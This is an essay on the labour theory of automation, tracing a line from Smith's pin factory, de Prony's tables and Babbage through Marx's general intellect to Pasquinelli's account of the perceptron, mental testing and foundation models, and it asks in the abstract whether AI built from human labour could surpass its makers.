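# The Labour Theory of Automation and the Possibility of Superintelligence

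## Divided labour, machines and the general intellect

According to the labour theory of automation, inventors design machines by copying the way people have already divided up a job. Workers first split the job into simple steps, which each of them repeats all day, and only then does somebody build a device to carry out the steps. The idea comes from the political economy of the industrial revolution, and Karl Marx relied on it in *Capital*. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli has revived it and extended it to artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that machine learning encodes the labour and knowledge of many people, which he distinguishes from intelligence as such.

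If he is right that AI consists of collective human work, can it still become an agent that surpasses its makers and escapes them? The theory concerns the origin of a design, which doesn't by itself show that a machine made from human work must stay within human limits. That conclusion needs further premises, and whether they are available depends partly on what AI systems are and partly on what the theory claims.

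Most AI systems today are models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. To train a model, engineers run examples through it, measure how far its output falls from the example, shift the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of a text, mostly using texts written by people. Pasquinelli (2023), in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, likens training to the trial and error through which industrial machines gradually took shape around routine tasks.

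In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The score can come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs correctly. People still decide what to reward, but nobody has to show the model a successful attempt first.

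An agent is a system that pursues a goal over a series of steps. It observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and continues, without a person approving each action. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser and running it in a loop. Calling a system an agent doesn't imply that it is conscious, and its goal may come from someone else.

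A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields. A chess program that beats every champion does not qualify, because it is superior in only one field. The definition doesn't specify how the system acquired its abilities or whether it has goals of its own, so a superintelligence need not be the escaping agent in the question above.

### From pins to logarithms

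Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop, where workers who each made only one part of the pin produced far more pins than they could have made alone. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, traces the example to studies by the French engineer Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, which also supplied the plates on pin-making in Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*. Smith also wrote that the invention of labour-saving machines "seems to have been originally owing to the division of labour".

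Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, takes that sentence as the first sketch of a labour theory of automation. The implied reasoning is that work has to become mechanical before a machine can take it over. Making a whole pin involves dozens of different movements and requires judging when to pass from one to the next, whereas a worker who only cuts wire repeats a single movement, which a lever and a blade can imitate.

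A project during the French Revolution seemed to settle whether the same holds for mental work. The government wanted new mathematical tables to go with the decimal metric system, and from 1791 the engineer Gaspard de Prony directed the work. The tables included the logarithms of some 200,000 numbers to at least fourteen decimal places. Astronomers and navigators needed printed tables of logarithms because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. De Prony had read Smith, and he decided to produce the logarithms by dividing the labour, as pin manufacturers did.

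De Prony sorted his staff by what they knew. He recalled in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that four or five mathematicians of great distinction were at the top and chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators, the algebraists, converted the formulas into starting numbers and instructions. Most of the staff, variously estimated at sixty to eighty people, knew little more than addition and subtraction. They filled seventeen folio volumes by hand.

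People who only added could produce logarithms by using the method of differences, which is easiest to see with square numbers. In a table, the first column lists the squares, the second lists the gaps between successive squares (the first differences), and the third lists the gaps between successive first differences (the second differences).

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
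|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | |
| 4 | 16 | | |

The second difference is always 2 because the gap between n² and (n + 1)² is 2n + 1, which grows by 2 each time n goes up by 1. Anyone who has the top row (0, 1 and 2) can therefore rebuild the table using only addition, since each entry plus its right-hand neighbour gives the entry below. To get the square after 16, they add 2 to the last gap, 7, which gives 9, and then add 9 to 16, which gives 25. For the next square, 9 + 2 = 11 and 25 + 11 = 36. A person can keep doing this without knowing that the numbers are squares.

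Menabrea and Lovelace, in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, state the rule for any polynomial. If its highest power is m, the mth differences are all equal, so cubes need three columns of differences and fourth powers need four. Logarithms are not polynomials, but a polynomial can approximate them closely over a short range. The small error grows with repeated addition, so someone must periodically calculate a new starting value by a different method. De Prony's algebraists did this at every two-hundredth number. The adders calculated the numbers in between twice, independently, and the algebraists compared the two sets of results to catch mistakes.

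De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the adders with the most limited intelligence, who led, he wrote, "an automatic existence, so to speak". The remark is snobbish, but it greatly impressed Charles Babbage.

### Babbage's engine and Babbage's wages

In an 1822 letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, the English mathematician and writer on political economy Charles Babbage considered which of de Prony's staff an engine could replace. It could replace all the adders. The algebraists would give their numbers to the engine, a few attendants would look after it, and the number of calculators would fall from ninety-six to twelve. Babbage had already built a small model that could tabulate any formula with a constant second difference. In two trials it produced thirty-three and forty-four figures a minute. In another, a friend copying down the numbers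 was faster than the engine at first, but once the numbers reached four figures, the engine was at least as fast.

The mechanism reproduces the adder's work, with a dial for each column on the adder's sheet and a round of hammering for each addition. Menabrea, an Italian military engineer whose account Ada Lovelace translated into English, asks the reader to imagine three dials with needles at 2, 5 and 9. A hammer on the first dial strikes twice, moving the second needle from 5 to 7. A hammer on the second dial then strikes seven times, moving the third needle from 9 to 16, the next square.

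Babbage drew two general ideas from cases like this and published both in 1832 in a manual for manufacturers. The first was that the way a workshop divides its labour suggests the design of a machine. Once every process has been reduced to the use of some simple tool, he wrote, "the union of all these tools, actuated by one moving power, constitutes a machine".

Babbage's other idea, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, is that dividing a job lets an employer pay for exactly the skill each process needs. A man who could earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend part of it turning a wheel, which somebody else would do for sixpence (half a shilling). By the same logic, an accomplished mathematician should not be adding columns of figures. The American Marxist Harry Braverman rediscovered this rule in 1974 and named it the Babbage principle.

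Suppose a job takes 40 hours, of which 10 are hard and 30 are easy, and that skilled workers cost 6 shillings an hour and unskilled workers 2. If one skilled worker does everything, the employer pays the skilled rate even for the easy hours, for a total of 40 × 6 = 240 shillings. If the employer splits the job, the hard hours cost 10 × 6 = 60 shillings and the easy hours 30 × 2 = 60, so the total halves to 120, although nobody works any faster and the product is the same. The employer also now has a separate price for each kind of task, and can work out that a machine to do the easy part is worth having if it costs less than 60 shillings per job.

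The two ideas can conflict, however, because dividing labour makes it cheaper and so reduces what a machine can save. In the worked example, an engine that took over the skilled worker's easy hours would have saved 180 shillings before the division of labour, but saves only 60 after it. Daston's history broadly fits this, and Babbage took a long time to be proved right about the machine. De Prony's tables were never published in full, Babbage completed only part of his Difference Engine, and reliable calculating machines came into wide use only from the 1870s. When the British *Nautical Almanac* wanted to lease a punched-card machine in 1928 to compute the positions of the Moon, its superintendent estimated the cost at about £607, against £500 a year for the old method. The new methods eventually became at least 20 per cent cheaper, with the help of low-paid unmarried women and a great deal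 of planning by their supervisors. Georges Bolle, a French railway accountant of the period, summed up the lesson as "First organize, then mechanize".

Bolle's four-word motto could serve as a summary of the labour theory, but it raises the question of who did the organising. Daston argues that the key people in de Prony's scheme were the algebraists, who broke a difficult formula into steps so small that an adder, and later a machine, could perform them. She calls their skill analytical intelligence. The adders received the method of differences, a piece of mathematics, on a sheet of instructions from above; they did not discover it by cooperating with one another. The case strongly supports the labour theory if the theory means that machines take their design from a division of labour, but offers little support if it means that ordinary workers invented the design in the course of their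 work. Supporters can answer that the algebraists were workers too, which is true, but this widens "labour" to include much of what other people would call science.

### What Marx took from Babbage

Marx read Babbage closely. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) he used Babbage's work to argue against the French socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, who had treated machinery as the opposite of the division of labour. Marx thought a machine recombined the operations that the division of labour had separated. Ten years later, in the notebooks that became the *Grundrisse*, he argued that machinery had mostly arisen from breaking down work "through the division of labour" until a mechanism could take the workers' places, rather than from science. He granted that in advanced industry invention becomes a business and applied science does design machines. That concession deserves some weight when the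 machine is an AI model, since the firms that build such models are in the business of invention.

*Capital* (1867) makes a similar historical argument. Marx observed that the steam engine existed from the end of the seventeenth century but set off no industrial revolution for about a hundred years. Manufacturers then began to mount many tools on one machine, and such machines needed more power than human muscles could give. The reorganised workshop therefore needed a better steam engine. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, generalises from this passage that changes in how people work together drive changes in technology, and that the technology speeds things up only afterwards.

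Marx distinguished living labour, the work people are doing now, from dead labour, the past work stored in machines and materials. When a weaver works at a power loom, the weaver's effort is living labour, and the loom holds the dead labour of the mechanics who built it. Living labour comes first, but in the factory dead labour commands it, as Omodeo remarks in *The Social Dialectics of AI*, a review of Pasquinelli's work. The loom sets the pace and the weaver keeps up. On the labour theory, a trained AI model is also dead labour, and an unusually large store of it.

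The other term is the collective worker, in German *Gesamtarbeiter*, by which Marx meant the whole body of cooperating workers as one producer. Some operations call for strength, others for skill or close attention, and hardly anyone has all three in the same measure. When the right people are at the right posts, Marx wrote, the body they form has "all the qualities necessary for production in an equal degree of excellence". The collective worker is therefore better at the job than any of its members. Marx also insisted that this body belongs to the capitalist, who hires its members one by one and owns what they make together. He adopted the analysis of Babbage, who had taken the master's point of view and admired the master's arrangement of the workshop, but he credited the machine to the workers.

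So the nineteenth-century theory already included an entity, the collective worker, that is made wholly of human labour and outdoes any individual human at a given task. This is a reason not to infer too quickly that something with a social origin has human limits, at least if the limit is what one person can do. It doesn't support the idea of escape, because the collective worker consists of people, who can stop working.

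### The "Fragment on Machines"

Later writers most often apply Marx's phrase "general intellect" to AI. It is his name for a society's shared knowledge and skill when these become a force of production. The phrase comes from a passage in the *Grundrisse*, which he wrote in the winter of 1857–58, chiefly to clarify his own ideas. There he described railways, telegraphs and self-acting spinning machines as organs of the human brain, made by human hands. He wrote that their growth shows how far "general social knowledge has become a direct force of production", and how far social life has come under the control of the general intellect.

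Marx predicted that labour time would stop making sense as a measure of wealth. Capitalists, he reasoned, keep cutting the labour time that each product takes, yet they go on measuring wealth by labour time. As science and machinery do more of the producing, the direct labour of individuals counts for less and less. The productive forces that capital has developed then become the material conditions to blow its foundation "sky-high".

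The *Grundrisse*, which contains the "Fragment on Machines", first appeared in Moscow in 1939, and a complete English translation followed in 1973. The Fragment's title became common after Raniero Panzieri printed the passage separately in 1964 in *Quaderni Rossi*, the journal of *operaismo*, an Italian Marxist current that put workers' struggles at the centre of economic history. After 1989 a younger generation of that current, led by the philosopher Paolo Virno, read the Fragment as a forecast of the knowledge economy. Others took it up during the dot-com crash and again in debates about AI. Virno himself joked that people turned to it in times of difficulty, as the hero of a western quotes the Old Testament.

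Marx used the term "general intellect" only once, in English in the middle of a German text, and scholars have had to guess where he found it. Virno took it as an echo of Aristotle and Rousseau. Pasquinelli proposes a more immediate source, William Thompson's *An Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* (1824). Thompson was one of the so-called Ricardian socialists, who used David Ricardo's economics to argue that workers were losing the fruits of their own labour. He writes of the "general intellect" and of workers' "general intellectual powers", which he says the factory stunts. He also makes an argument Marx would need, that knowledge was once the handmaid of labour but has become "an instrument, capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it".

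There is decent evidence that Marx took the phrase "general intellect" from Thompson. He quotes that line of Thompson's in a footnote to *Capital*, where he covers the same ground as in the Fragment. This is not proof, because Marx could have picked up the phrase elsewhere. Britain in the 1820s had a popular campaign for workers' education, the March of Intellect, and in 1828 *The London Magazine* praised the progress of the country's "general intellect". It is more certain that Marx drew on Thompson's argument than that he borrowed the phrase from him.

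Another Ricardian socialist, Thomas Hodgskin, was more hopeful. In lectures at the London Mechanics' Institution, published in 1827, he described knowledge as something a whole population builds up, which grows as people multiply and obeys different laws from capital. He and Thompson both emphasised mental labour. Marx learned from both but avoided the term. Pasquinelli argues that this was because talk of mental labour flattered the gifted artisan and the heroic engineer, while Marx wanted a political subject that included everybody on the shop floor. In *Capital*, the collective worker therefore takes the role that the general intellect had in the notebooks. This is an interpretation, since Marx never says he replaced one with the other, but it explains why the phrase "general intellect" disappeared, and it locates social knowledge in the way people divide and combine their work.

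Several scholars think the Fragment is less important than its fame suggests. From a close reading, Spence (2019) argues in *Marx against Marx* that general intellect is not its main theme. The German Marx scholar Michael Heinrich calls the Fragment a "Marxian misconception" in the title of an essay. He argues that Marx overcame it in *Capital*, where the treatment of relative surplus value is an implicit critique of the earlier text.

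Relative surplus value is the extra value an employer gains when rising productivity shortens the part of the working day that covers wages. In a ten-hour day, workers might need five hours to produce the equivalent of their own keep, leaving five for the employer. If better machinery halves the labour that goes into food and clothing, their keep takes two and a half hours and the employer gets seven and a half. Reducing the labour per product therefore raises profit here, although it was supposed to undermine the system. The system can continue this way as long as there are still workers whose day it can divide up. Marx had also written the Fragment during a financial crisis, which had passed without bringing capitalism down by the time *Capital* appeared.

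Pasquinelli accepts Heinrich's point and connects it with Babbage. If dividing labour sorts people into grades of skill and pay, and a machine embodies that division, then every new machine gives its owner another chance to re-grade the work and get more out of it. On this account, a society's knowledge can accumulate in machines without limit and leave the owners stronger than before. Pasquinelli therefore rejects the Fragment's forecast of collapse but keeps its picture of social knowledge stored in machines and controlled by people other than those who produced it.

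## Pasquinelli's history of AI, from factories to the perceptron

In *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli (2023) extends this account of machinery to the twentieth century. He argues that the design of AI comes from labour and social relations, and rejects the usual view that AI grew out of attempts to copy the brain or to discover the rules of thought.

Pasquinelli's argument begins with the idea he finds in Smith, that work becomes mechanical before a machine takes it over. Employers also measure work, and some of the instruments they use to measure it turn into machines. In the twentieth century, managers and governments had to oversee whole populations instead of single workshops, and they needed ways to find patterns in large amounts of data. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind almost all current AI, automated that task. Pasquinelli's main example is the perceptron,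 an early network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957.

### Timing the worker

Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Taylor began promoting "scientific management", in which managers timed every movement in a job and prescribed the quickest way to do it. Braverman, who named the Babbage principle, thought Taylor understood it better than anyone else of his time. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth later photographed workers' movements, and Aleksei Gastev did much the same in the Soviet Union. Such a study gives the manager a description of the job that no longer depends on the worker, which is roughly what an engineer needs to build a machine to replace the worker.

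Alan Turing applied similar reasoning to computers in a 1947 lecture. He divided the people around a planned machine, the Automatic Computing Engine, into "masters", who would write its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it cards. He said the machine would in time replace both, because "as soon as any technique becomes at all stereotyped" somebody can write instructions for a computer to do it. He expected some masters to defend their jobs by making their work seem mysterious. Pasquinelli quotes the lecture mainly for its language of class, but it is also a clear statement of the labour theory's first step.

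The claim about measuring instruments is harder to support. Pasquinelli's example is the clock, which factory owners used to measure labour time and which, he says, Babbage later used in the Difference Engine. This is weak evidence, since clockwork had many other uses. Punched cards developed in the opposite direction, from controlling machines to measuring people. Joseph-Marie Jacquard's cards controlled looms from 1801, and in 1890 the United States census used Herman Hollerith's punched-card machine to count the population.

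Pasquinelli relies on Romano Alquati, an Italian sociologist who belonged to *operaismo*, for the link between labour and information. In the early 1960s Alquati studied the Olivetti factory at Ivrea, which made typewriters and computers. His method, the workers' inquiry, used individual and group interviews and gave the workers an active part in the research. He found that the factory's information system extended its bureaucracy down to the assembly line, where it collected "control information" about the staff. He also described a flow in the other direction, which he called valorising information. It consisted of the measurements and small decisions that workers constantly made at their machines, which gave the product its form.

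Alquati thought recording workers' judgements as numbers mattered because it turned what workers knew into figures for economic planning. For example, a worker might hear that a drill is running badly and slow it down, a judgement that the plan for the job did not include. If the system records the new speed as a number, the planners can use it later without asking the worker.

Alquati's study is good evidence that an industrial information system can use workers' judgement, but it cannot show where neural networks came from, because he did his research after Rosenblatt had invented the perceptron.

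### Patterns in a whole society

A master could sketch the work of one factory in a flow chart and time it with a clock, but the social division of labour, the distribution of tasks and skills across a whole society, is far too large for that. The historian James Beniger argued that information technologies spread from the late nineteenth century because Western economies were producing more goods than they could manage and distribute. He called the result a "control revolution". Pasquinelli adds a cause that Beniger left out: owners and states were also responding to strikes, urban conflict and struggles against colonial rule.

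He connects this change of scale to a change in the logic of machines. An assembly line resembles a list of if/then rules, and early computers were good at following such lists. Rules work badly when there are too many possible cases. A grid of 20 by 20 black or white squares, for example, can show 2⁴⁰⁰ different pictures, a number with 121 digits, so nobody could write a rule for each. A system that recognises things in pictures needs a way to generalise from a few examples.

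The economist Friedrich Hayek, a champion of free markets, had a theory of how brains and societies do this. In a 1945 essay he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among its members, and that prices coordinate them although nobody has all of it. In *The Sensory Order* (1952) he described the nervous system as an instrument that classifies stimuli through the connections between neurons, and speculated that a machine could do something similar. Omodeo spells out the theory's political implication, that nobody can direct the market because nobody can grasp its order. Pasquinelli reverses the theory, arguing that the categories people use to sort the world come from a social division of labour, with all its conflicts, and that Hayek mistook a social product for a spontaneous order.

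Rosenblatt knew Hayek's work, and in his 1961 monograph *Principles of Neurodynamics* he credited Hayek and the psychologist Donald Hebb with the idea that pathways in the brain strengthen through use. But he was crediting Hayek's psychology, and Hayek had drafted the core of *The Sensory Order* as a student in 1920, before he made his name as an economist. This weakens the connection from markets to Hayek's theory of mind, and from there to the perceptron.

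### How the perceptron worked

Rosenblatt first ran the perceptron in 1957 as a program on an IBM mainframe. After fifty trials with punched cards, it could reportedly tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The US Navy funded the project because it wanted to automate the recognition of targets, such as enemy vessels, in radar, sonar and visual data. A purpose-built machine, the Mark I Perceptron, followed in 1960. Its camera had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors.

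Each sensor gives one number for brightness, so an image becomes a list of 400 numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 400 fix a point in a space of 400 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but it still has distances, and images that differ only slightly lie close together. To sort images into two classes, the machine needs a boundary with one class on each side. In *What is AI?*, an interview with Anderson (2024), Pasquinelli called this use of many dimensions the revolution behind current AI, because researchers had tried to recognise images in two dimensions and failed.

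In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

ŷ = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and otherwise ŷ = 0

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, θ is the threshold and ŷ is the machine's answer. The points at which the total exactly equals θ form the boundary. With two inputs the boundary is a straight line, and with more inputs it is the flat equivalent, called a hyperplane. Training moves the boundary by changing the weights:

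w ← w + η(y − ŷ)x

Here y is the correct answer, or label, and η sets the size of the step. If the machine is right, y − ŷ is 0 and the weights don't change. The rule raises the weights of the active inputs if the machine answered 0 when the label was 1, and lowers them if it answered 1 when the label was 0.

For example, a perceptron with two sensors, left and right, can be trained to output 1 when a card has its mark on the left. Its weights start at 0.2 and 0.6, with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5. A card with a left mark gives the inputs (1, 0). The total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, below the threshold, so the perceptron outputs 0 although the label is 1. The update adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0), and the weights become 0.7 and 0.6. The second weight does not change because its input was 0, and the training is complete after one more correction.

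| Card | Inputs | Label y | Total | Answer ŷ | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left mark | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | (0.7, 0.6) |
| Right mark | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | (0.7, 0.1) |
| Left mark | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | (0.7, 0.1) |
| Right mark | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | (0.7, 0.1) |

Suppose the trainer had wanted a 1 for marks on the right. The starting weights of 0.2 and 0.6 would have sorted both cards correctly, and training would not have changed them. Whether an answer counts as a mistake depends on y, which comes from outside the machine. Pasquinelli thinks this may be the most important thing about such classifiers. The arithmetic contains no concept of a ship or a face, so the output gets its meaning from a convention among people.

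He is right about that, but even if the Navy decides by convention that "ship" is a useful category, whether the smudge in a particular photograph is a ship is a matter of fact. A human labeller can get it wrong, and the label could just as well come from an instrument or from later events. The Mark I's manual also described "spontaneous learning", in which the machine divided patterns into classes of its own without labels.

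The real Mark I was more complicated than the formula suggests. Fixed connections, which could be random, ran from the 400 sensors to 512 association units. Adjustable weights linked those units to eight response units, for a total of 512 × 8 = 4,096 weights. Pasquinelli gives this total but says each of the eight perceptrons had 400 adjustable weights, when the correct number is 512. Elsewhere he identifies the machine with a computer that John von Neumann used for the Manhattan Project, apparently confusing it with the Harvard Mark I. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a room-size grid of sensors that Rosenblatt developed at Cornell. The confusion about von Neumann's computer doesn't affect the argument, but the association units matter for judging where the design came from.

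### The debt to mental testing

Pasquinelli's most original claim is that the perceptron descends from psychometrics, the use of tests to measure mental abilities and traits. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman showed that children who did well on one aptitude test tended to do well on others. If each child takes four tests, the four scores can be plotted as a point in four dimensions. Spearman looked for the direction along which the children's points were most spread out. A child's position along that direction is a kind of average of the four scores, and he took it to measure one underlying faculty, which he called general intelligence, or *g*.

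Other psychologists disputed this almost from the start. Louis Thurstone replaced the single faculty with as many as seven "primary mental abilities", and in 1935 he published *The Vectors of Mind*, a textbook on the mathematics. A deeper objection is that a convenient average need not correspond to anything in the head. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that psychologists defined, measured and explained intelligence circularly, refining each step by reference to the others.

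Employers could use the numbers anyway. The American psychologist Lewis Terman wrote in 1919 that people with an IQ of 75 or below ordinarily belonged in unskilled labour, and that those between 75 and 85 were suited mainly to semi-skilled work. This probably interests Pasquinelli because the Babbage principle requires an employer to know which grade of skill to buy for each task, and a mental test seems to offer a way to grade an entire population.

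Rosenblatt trained in this tradition. For his doctorate at Cornell, he paid more than 200 students to answer a 600-item questionnaire about their childhood and families, and looked for clusters of similar answers that would reveal personality types. To process the results, he built the Electronic Profile Analyzing Computer (EPAC), which could do in two seconds what took fifteen minutes on a desk calculator. His thesis, finished in 1956, proposed a new technique for multivariate analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with many measurements at once. Pasquinelli owes the discovery of this background to Penn's *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), a history of AI in the United States that emphasises its place in systems of social control.

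EPAC fits the labour theory very well. Psychology laboratories gave such calculations to human computers, often women, so Rosenblatt mechanised a routine that already existed, much as Babbage had done. The theory is harder to extend from EPAC to the perceptron.

Pasquinelli told Anderson without qualification that Rosenblatt had automated the technique of psychometrics for image recognition. He is more careful in the book, where he writes that Rosenblatt noticed, "probably" towards the end of his doctorate, how closely a table of test scores resembled a digital image. The qualification is needed because Pasquinelli cites no letter or notebook in which Rosenblatt makes the connection. Such a document may be hard to find, since Dartmouth's *A Forgotten Pioneer of AI, Recovered Through Poetry and Biography* (2026) describes a deeply private man who left almost no public record of his life.

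Rosenblatt's own publications emphasise the brain. The abstract of *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) presents the theory of a hypothetical nervous system as a bridge between biophysics and psychology, and does not mention mental tests. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* he insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model". His contemporary Good (1959) counted him among those who hoped to learn about artificial intelligence from the physiology of the brain. In a 1960 remark reprinted in *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), Rosenblatt described a wider interest in networks of which nervous systems were only one kind. Pasquinelli's list of the people Rosenblatt credited for his ideas includes neurologists, cyberneticians and Gestalt psychologists (who studied how people perceive whole shapes), but no psychometrician.

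Inventors do not always report their influences reliably, and a habit of thought formed while writing a thesis may go unacknowledged. Statistics undoubtedly mattered to Rosenblatt. The 1958 abstract recommends a "quantitative statistical approach", and at a symposium near London that year he said that the perceptron's mathematics had more in common with particle physics than with digital computers. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has also shown that statistics took over American psychology in this period. By 1955 more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in its leading journals used statistical inference. But Gigerenzer's evidence is about Rosenblatt's surroundings, and statistical inference is a different technique from the factor analysis of Spearman and Thurstone.

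The methods also differ in ways that limit how much of the perceptron can be traced to factor analysis. Both treat a list of numbers as a point in space and use weighted sums. But factor analysis summarises how the points are spread, with no right answers to aim at, whereas the perceptron's update rule corrects mistakes. A table of test scores also has nothing like the Mark I's random wiring. In a footnote, Pasquinelli traces the training procedure to a 1954 computer simulation of self-organising systems by Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark. In another, he remarks that Vladimir Vapnik developed support vector machines, which also separate points with a hyperplane, independently in the Soviet Union. If Vapnik did so without drawing on American mental testing, the geometry doesn't depend on it.

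Rosenblatt still plausibly owed psychometrics a debt for the way he represented an image. In *From Algorithmic Thinking to Thinking Machines*, Pasquinelli makes a broader claim, that machine learning took shape where electromechanical engineering met statistics. The record supports this version much better. It also weakens the charge, which Omodeo reports with approval, that psychometrics is the "original sin" of AI. If a face-recognition system discriminates today, the cause must lie in its data, design or use, and the origin of the weighted sum doesn't establish a fault in any of these.

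### Neurons and telegraphs

Textbooks trace the perceptron to different origins. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter on the history of neural networks, starts in 1943 with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts, then moves to Hebb and Rosenblatt. McCulloch and Pitts described an idealised neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. They showed that networks of these neurons could carry out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. The formula for ŷ is essentially their neuron with weights that training can adjust, so it is closer to their work than to anything in Spearman.

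Hebb's contribution to the perceptron is less direct than textbooks suggest. He proposed that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active at the same time. This rule strengthens wrong answers as readily as right ones, whereas Rosenblatt's rule changes connections only when the machine makes an error. Pasquinelli is therefore right that it is generous to call the Mark I an implementation of Hebb's idea.

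Pasquinelli answers the textbook history as a whole by arguing that McCulloch and Pitts saw the brain as communications equipment. Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 that electrical switches could perform AND, OR and NOT, and the German physiologist Emil Du Bois-Reymond had compared nerves to the telegraph as early as 1851. According to Pasquinelli, engineers took from the brain a form of organisation that scientists had projected onto it. This is a good point about where scientific metaphors come from, but it doesn't fully support his argument, because a telegraph network is not a division of labour and McCulloch and Pitts also relied on the observation that real neurons either fire or stay silent.

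Researchers also kept drawing ideas from biology. Rosenblatt discussed David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on the visual cortex of the cat. Pasquinelli himself reports that this research later inspired Kunihiko Fukushima's "neocognitron" of 1980 and Yann LeCun's network of 1989. These led to AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the present boom. This history is difficult to reconcile with the claim that imitation of the brain played no part in the networks' design.

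Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, makes a similar objection from political economy. He suggests that a history from below might have gone on to show how the division of labour in particular workplaces served as a model for modern AI, but the second half of the book turns instead to media history and the rise of neural networks. He says the book's account of the perceptron does not explain concretely how relations of production drove the technology. Pasquinelli (2024), in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, replied that the review had reversed the book's politics. He objected in particular to the suggestion that he was not interested in the victims of these technologies or in how AI copies capitalist labour and management.

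Kohlbry's point about evidence is stronger than his point about the author's interests. In a more favourable review, *Matteo Pasquinelli’s The Eye of the Master*, Levant accepts that the perceptron automated a "labour of perception", such as identifying ships in radar images. People did do this work, and Pasquinelli cites a 1961 article on using perceptrons to interpret photographs, which was a job for trained staff. But in his chapter on the perceptron, he doesn't try to show how photo interpreters divided up their task or how Rosenblatt's design followed that division, which he would have to do to match the case of de Prony's adders.

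Pasquinelli might not succeed, because in the nineteenth-century theory somebody has to break a job into mechanical steps before a machine can do it, and the perceptron was an attempt to automate a job that nobody had broken into steps. He admits as much when he calls pattern recognition outside the factory an act of open interpretation, not a strict procedure. A trainer needs only examples and, for most purposes, labels. Pasquinelli can answer that people must already have sorted the world into categories, and that this sorting is social work. But this requirement is much weaker than Babbage's, because the machine needs a record of the results of human work, and nobody has to know how people reached them. Hall complains in *30-Second Book Review No.3* that starting from a nineteenth-century theory of automation decides the politics of AI in advance. Here, that starting point also hides a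 change in how automation works.

### Beyond a single layer

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proved that a simple perceptron cannot learn certain tasks. The smallest example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the inputs (0, 0) to give 0, the threshold θ must be at least 0. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) to give 1, each weight must be greater than θ, so the two weights together must exceed 2θ. But for (1, 1) to give 0, the two weights together must be no greater than θ. No weights and threshold satisfy all these conditions, so a simple perceptron cannot learn "exclusive or" however long it is trained.

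Funding and interest moved away from neural networks. Pasquinelli accuses Minsky and Papert of trying to steer military money back to MIT. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, takes up the argument that scientists close a controversy by recruiting allies and resources, after which the losing side struggles to keep its views credible. This is also a social history of AI, but one driven by rivalry, rhetoric and grants, in which the division of labour plays little part.

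The technical solution was to add another layer to the network. One unit in the middle can detect "at least one input is 1" and another "both inputs are 1", and the final unit subtracts the second from the first. Rosenblatt had already proposed networks with several layers, but he had no efficient way to train them. Training labels give the correct output only for the final unit, so when the network makes a mistake, it is unclear which earlier weights caused it.

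Backpropagation, which became the standard method in the 1980s, solves this with calculus. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so a tiny change in any weight produces a tiny change in the error. It then works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, so training can correct all of them. The intermediate categories that emerge, such as edges or textures in an image, may be ones that nobody taught the network or used at work.

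Pasquinelli says less about this step. He treats the design of a training algorithm as a further level of problem-solving, separate from the network's structure, and likens it to approximation methods that mathematicians have used since antiquity. Those methods also have a social history, but it isn't the history of the factory. Nothing in Taylor, Alquati or Spearman would lead a reader to expect backpropagation.

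Pasquinelli explains why neural networks eventually succeeded, including where their data came from and why companies needed them, more convincingly than he explains the algorithm. Backpropagation was available for decades before neural networks dominated AI, but they had lacked, among other things, computing power and very large collections of data. By the 2010s internet companies were recording the location, age, language, education, job, contacts and interests of enormous numbers of people. Each attribute is another dimension, and the companies needed a way to find patterns in all of them together.

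## What Pasquinelli says today's models encode, and why he rejects superintelligence

The networks that companies trained on this data grew into foundation models. Engineers train such a model once, on an enormous collection of text, images and other material, and then adapt it to many tasks. GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, is the best-known example. Pasquinelli ends *The Eye of the Master* with foundation models because he thinks they come closer than any earlier machine to mechanising the general intellect.

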